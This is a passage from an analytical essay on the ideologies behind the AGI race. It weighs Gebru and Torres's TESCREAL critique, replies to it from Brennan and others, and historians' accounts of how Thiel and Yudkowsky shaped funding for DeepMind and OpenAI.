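But the replacement terms were not much clearer. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* calls it remarkable that AGI is the stated goal of some of the world's best-funded organisations yet has no agreed definition. OpenAI changed its own definition within five years. "Benefit" and "solve intelligence" are even vaguer. Amodei objected that "AGI" was imprecise, but this was not his only reason for avoiding it.

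The simpler fact that a company could make and sell an AGI but not a singularity may have mattered more. A company needs a name for something it can make, which would explain why "AGI" entered the mission texts and "singularity" did not, even though people argue about the meaning of both. The founders did not give this explanation themselves.

### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, argue that the change of language hides how the pursuit of AGI carries transhumanist and eugenic ideas forward. They call these ideas TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Goertzel's version of cosmism, people will merge with technology. Longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future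 is a key moral priority.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI and begins its answer with eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarises there how Francis Galton and his followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. This first wave of eugenics declined in the 1970s. A second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

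Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave of eugenics but trace it back to the first, since it was developed by twentieth-century eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957. They link the other six ideologies to transhumanism by pointing to the many people who belong to several of the groups and to the groups' shared expectation of either paradise or doom. They also quote discriminatory remarks by leading members, and they regard the groups' preoccupation with IQ as inherited from the eugenicists.

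Funding connects these ideas to the companies. Jaiswal lists Thiel, Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Altman among the wealthy people who, according to the paper, subscribe to the ideologies or their vision of the future. The paper argues that tens of billions of dollars from such people have motivated much of the funding and research on AGI.

In *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry that names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Torres explains how the ideology is supposed to lead people to build AGI. Torres describes a vision of "posthumans" who spread through the universe. In this vision, a superintelligent AGI could design their paradise, and they would probably never reach it without one. People who accept this should want to build AGI as quickly as possible, provided its builders can control it.

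If Gebru and Torres are right, the most common words in the table express the movement's ideas. "Benefits all of humanity" would be its paradise in plainer language, and "safe" would refer to its apocalypse. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point, that companies and investors present AGI as an ethical obligation. One of its examples is OpenAI's hope that AGI will be "an amplifier of humanity" while the company navigates "massive risks".

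The paper also argues that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against its intended uses and such a system has no list of them. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes. They add that calling AGI a safety problem lets companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while releasing unsafe products. None of this depends on their claims about eugenics. The companies' safety frameworks address only part of the argument, because a developer can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon but cannot test for a use that nobody has thought of.

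The history of the three companies supports some of the paper's other claims. The Singularity Institute grew out of the Extropian list, the institute's main backer became DeepMind's main early investor, and people close to effective altruism financed Anthropic. The paper's claim about eugenics has much less support in the companies' own texts, none of which discusses heredity. The best clue in its favour may be that Goertzel associated the name AGI with IQ testing, but Legg's formula for intelligence doesn't involve human heredity.

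### The replies

*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects that this kind of argument "proves too much", because anyone could use it to discredit any idea by grouping it with bad ones. That would be a good reply to a random list, but the groups on this one are linked through people such as Yudkowsky, who was a regular on the Extropian mailing list, founded the Singularity Institute and started LessWrong. These links show that the groups are related, but not that someone who accepts one group's ideas must accept the others'.

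*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves. It traces their attack on "millenarianism", the expectation of a coming paradise, to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. This does not refute Gebru and Torres, and by the same reasoning Huxley's eugenics does not refute transhumanism. Evidence about what people believe now is more useful, and Gebru and Torres do provide some by quoting leading members.

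Brennan's reply concedes that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. They write that a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice above all that both sides wanted to choose their leaders by voting. But Brennan accuses Torres of confusing the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

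Worrying about AI does not require transhumanism. Someone who does not want to live forever or settle other planets can still fear being killed by a machine. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise it freely, because he was concerned about the potentially devastating effects of its AI. In 2015, Amodei warned GiveWell that AI might upset nuclear deterrence, which is an ordinary worry about war.

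Gebru and Torres had allowed for part of this reply, writing that the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal" accepts them. An ideology could drive a race through a few founders and funders while most engineers ignored it, so Brennan's point about individuals doesn't settle what caused the race. But the claim then depends on who funds the companies. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the ideologies a central reason why OpenAI, "funded primarily by Microsoft", and Google DeepMind were trying to create AGI. Microsoft and Google had obvious commercial reasons to want powerful AI. The ideologies explain how the companies got started much better than why the race continued.

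When Brennan's article *The TESCREAL Bungle* appeared on the same forum, readers disagreed about the charge of eugenics. One said that transhumanists do want to use genetic engineering so that people are born with more desirable abilities, and that some people call this eugenics. Another pointed to the novels of Iain M. Banks, whose characters routinely use genetic modification in a socialist society without racial or gender hierarchies. Much of the dispute is about whether "eugenics" means any attempt to improve inherited traits or only coercive and discriminatory ones.

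In November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh were still discussing what was wrong with the acronym. They had earlier written an essay attacking it from the left, and they aimed to offer an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" without giving up on futurism.

In May 2026 Torres replied to several critics through Religion News Service. Brennan had said it was misleading to group Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, with people who expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Brennan did admit that the groups resemble each other, comparing them to Lutherans who hate other kinds of Lutherans most. Torres considers their differences "family disputes" among people who share almost everything else. Many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and the accelerationists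 think it is, but in Torres's view both want to colonise space. Torres's description fits Yudkowsky and the more radical accelerationists better than it fits Andreessen as Brennan describes him.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the TESCREAL account was highly polemical and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that the framework was new and increasingly used, and that there was good reason to be upset about such a powerful movement. This reply explains the tone but does not address the missing strands, which matter for these companies because Brockman's interest in AI began with a 1950 paper by Turing and Hassabis took his research plan from neuroscience.

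### How historians weigh the movement

Among the writers who have studied the founders closely, Keach Hagey gives the movement the largest role. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, she argues that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation led Altman to steer Y Combinator towards "hard tech", including AI, and that their conversations about DeepMind's progress then contributed to the idea of OpenAI. If so, Thiel did more for OpenAI than his donation suggests. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of Hagey's biography of Altman, calls Thiel a mentor to both Altman and Yudkowsky.

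Mallaby and Hodson both describe the movement as mainly a source of money for Hassabis. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis extensively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, and Hassabis might have preferred to sound like a scientist rather than a singularitarian. Hodson wrote without Hassabis's cooperation and relied largely on anonymous sources. Because their sources were so different, their agreement is better evidence than either account alone.

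Hagey's view is compatible with theirs, since Thiel and Yudkowsky could have been essential to DeepMind's funding without having persuaded Hassabis of anything. The Critic's reviewer combines the two views, writing that superintelligence was a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Page and the rationalists made it mainstream, and that Hassabis used this network to fund his start-up. The reviewer thinks Mallaby should have pressed harder on whether Hassabis believed in AGI. Hodson's evidence that Hassabis was planning a career in AI at 20 suggests that he did.

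It is harder to say whether DeepMind could have started without Thiel. If the first investors all paid the same price per share, Founders Fund supplied £1.41 million of about £2.05 million, or 69 per cent. The remaining £640,000 would have paid for a much smaller laboratory, and some of the investors who supplied it might not have invested without a well-known fund alongside them. Other backers were hard to find.

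Two later investors, Musk and Tallinn, also had ties to the same circle. Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and Tallinn was a Summit speaker. When Founders Fund broke its promise to invest in the third round, Hassabis found a replacement, but by then he had a working laboratory to show.

By late 2012, Thiel thought DeepMind had become too mainstream. Hassabis could probably have raised the money without him by waiting two years, but he would have lost his head start. That delay might also have postponed OpenAI, which Musk and Altman founded partly to counter DeepMind after Google had bought it.
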